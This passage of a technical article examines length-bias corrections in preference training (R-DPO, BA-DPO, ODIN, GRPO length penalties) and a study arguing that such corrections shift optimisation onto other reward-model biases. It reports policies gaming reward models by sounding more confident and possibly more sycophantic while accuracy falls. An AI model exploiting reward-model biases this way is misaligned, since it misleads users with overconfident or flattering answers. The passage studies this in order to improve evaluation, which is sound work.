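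R-DPO's overshoot may also come from the value of $\alpha$ rather than the method. Ferrara and colleagues report results for only two strengths. The stronger, $\alpha = 0.02$, cut the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens and lowered their quality score below that of the model before preference training. If the gap and answer length both change linearly between DPO ($\alpha = 0$) and R-DPO at $\alpha = 0.005$, the gap would reach zero at about 0.0038 for the smaller model and 0.0036 for the larger, with answers averaging about 329 and 335 tokens, close to BA-DPO's lengths. Nobody has tested those values on this dataset, but BA-DPO's main advantage could be that it sets a reasonable strength automatically.

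On pairs of similar length, none of these small models predicted the labels much better than guessing. Most of what DPO taught the 0.5B model about MultiPref's labels was to prefer the longer response, so BA-DPO and R-DPO left little to compare once they removed that preference.

It is also unclear whether the shorter answers were worse. The quality scores came from a Skywork reward model, and for the 8B models they rise with answer length, from 4.9 before preference training to 5.7 for R-DPO, 6.1 for BA-DPO, 6.5 for DPO and 6.7 for SamPO. The lower scores could reflect real losses from shortening or the reward model's bias toward longer answers. A human comparison at matched lengths would help, but Ferrara and colleagues used no judge other than the reward model.

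### Correcting a reward model

Developers who train a separate reward model can apply the same idea. ODIN, from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, or heads. During training, one head learns the part of the preference that correlates with length, and the other learns the rest. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the remaining score. BA-DPO does something similar inside the DPO loss, where $\theta$ serves as the length head and developers drop it after training.

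ODIN has the same difficulty as BA-DPO, because the labels don't determine which head should get the credit when a longer answer is also more complete. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, the policy trained with ODIN wrote shorter answers but won far less often, so the discarded head may have contained useful information.

Other methods correct a reward model after it has been trained. One, published in 2025, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts that curve from the reward. Fein and colleagues' 2026 method, described earlier, removes a length direction from the reward model's internal state. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tests both methods on five reward models, using each model to pick the best of many sampled answers.

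Across all AlpacaEval answers, the curve method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models then tended to score shorter ones higher, and in three of them this tendency was stronger than the original within-prompt correlation. On GSM8K, all five models tended to score longer answers higher after the correction.

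The selected answers' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval fell for two reward models and rose for two, and their accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one. The curve removes the average relationship between length and reward over many prompts, which can differ from the relationship among answers to a single prompt. Fein and colleagues' method did better, with improvements for four of the five reward models, but it also lowered quality in at least one setting.

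A developer can also leave the reward model alone and penalise length when training the policy, as GR3 does. A simpler version subtracts a fixed amount per token, like R-DPO's penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* examines this correction in more detail than any other.

### When a length penalty shifts the problem

The experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using a Skywork reward model. The policy received

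$$R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100}$$

so each 100 tokens cost $\lambda$ points. The researchers tried $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, with four training runs each. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

| Measure | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
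| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer comes with higher confidence than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words. With the penalty, answers were 17% shorter, and the model got far fewer questions right while stating slightly higher confidence. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

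Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the changes. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when the policy can no longer earn reward through length, optimisation shifts to another feature that the reward model overvalues. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so dropping hedges can both reduce the length penalty and raise the reward model's score.

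That explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may have left the model less room to recall relevant facts before reaching a conclusion. If so, the penalty harmed accuracy directly, even without the model exploiting confidence. The experiment changes the penalty without holding confidence fixed, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

The penalty was also strong relative to the KL term. With $\lambda = 8$ and $\beta = 0.02$, the formula for the best policy divides an answer's weight by about 55 for each extra token. For R-DPO on MultiPref, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.05. This comparison is rough, because the reward scales differ and GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Still, a milder penalty might do less damage. GR3 uses a much weaker penalty, but its reported scores don't cover confidence or factual accuracy, so we can't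 tell from them whether it does.

On MultiPref, R-DPO at $\alpha = 0.02$ shortened answers drastically but raised the share with Markdown to 70%, compared with 62% for DPO. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that the pressure moved from length to formatting. BA-DPO has a similar weakness if a developer declares only one of two biases. In the test with names, declaring only the preference for women's names removed 28% of that bias, compared with 89% when the developer also declared the preference for names common among Black Americans.

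A length penalty could also favour sycophantic answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyses 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. In the GRPO experiment, however, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

### Why tests on fixed data miss these changes

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as RewardBench, to see whether it still ranks good answers above bad ones and whether its scores still correlate with length. The trained policy's answers can differ from those in the test set, and length may relate differently to other features in them.

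*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no test of this kind can always tell a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof uses an example in which every answer has three features, which can be thought of as length, confidence and true quality. The reward model adds all three, and the correction removes length. The features are uncorrelated in the test set, so removing length looks harmless.

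The example then trains policies from four reference models. Each reference model's answers have normally distributed features, all with a variance of 1, and the four models differ only in how length goes together with the other two features. Removing length from the reward changes the policy's average confidence and quality by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{confidence})}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{quality})}{\beta}$$

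where the covariances describe the reference model's answers. This is the same kind of relationship that determined how much training lengthens answers. With $\beta = 1$, the four cases are:

| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, with a side effect |
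| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Worse answers, with a side effect |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test scores are identical. Confidence rose in the GRPO experiment, which would correspond to a negative covariance, in which longer answers contain more hedging.

A correction can also change the scale of the rewards without changing the order of the answers. If it doubles every reward, any accuracy based on that order stays the same, but the best policy changes as if $\beta$ had been halved, so it moves further from the reference model.

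The proof shows that fixed tests can fail, but not how often. It also relies on test answers that differ from the reference model's. If the test set consists of the reference model's own answers, a developer can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what training will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers the reference model rarely writes, because the test set contains few of them.

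The paper also reviews 30 published works on reducing biases in preference training, including R-DPO and the methods of Singhal, Bu, Fein and their colleagues. None reports enough evidence to establish that it removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or lowering quality. Quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works, although the evidence for two of those comes from the paper's own re-evaluation. Another twelve report better results from the trained policy but don't track enough other features, and the remaining thirteen don't measure the change in the policy's quality. None of the 30 measures the trained policy's confidence.

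This is a demanding standard, and an unreported measurement doesn't mean that a method failed. Several of the twelve may well have worked. But a length-controlled win rate can't rule out the problem in the GRPO experiment, because it doesn't measure whether the model has become more confident or more sycophantic.

To find such changes, a developer needs to train one policy with the correction and one without it, then compare their answers to the same prompts. A cheaper version uses each reward model to pick the best of many sampled answers. For any feature $\phi$, the quantity to report is

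$$\Delta_\phi = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{corrected}}}\big[\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{uncorrected}}}\big[\phi(x,y)\big]$$

*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends measuring length, stated confidence, sycophancy and correctness, and repeating the comparison with at least two reference models from different families. It also recommends reporting the scale of the reward before and after the correction. For a length correction, the test of correctness should include questions that the model answers in its own words, since multiple-choice accuracy did not show the decline in the GRPO experiment. The comparison still covers only the features the developer chose to measure.
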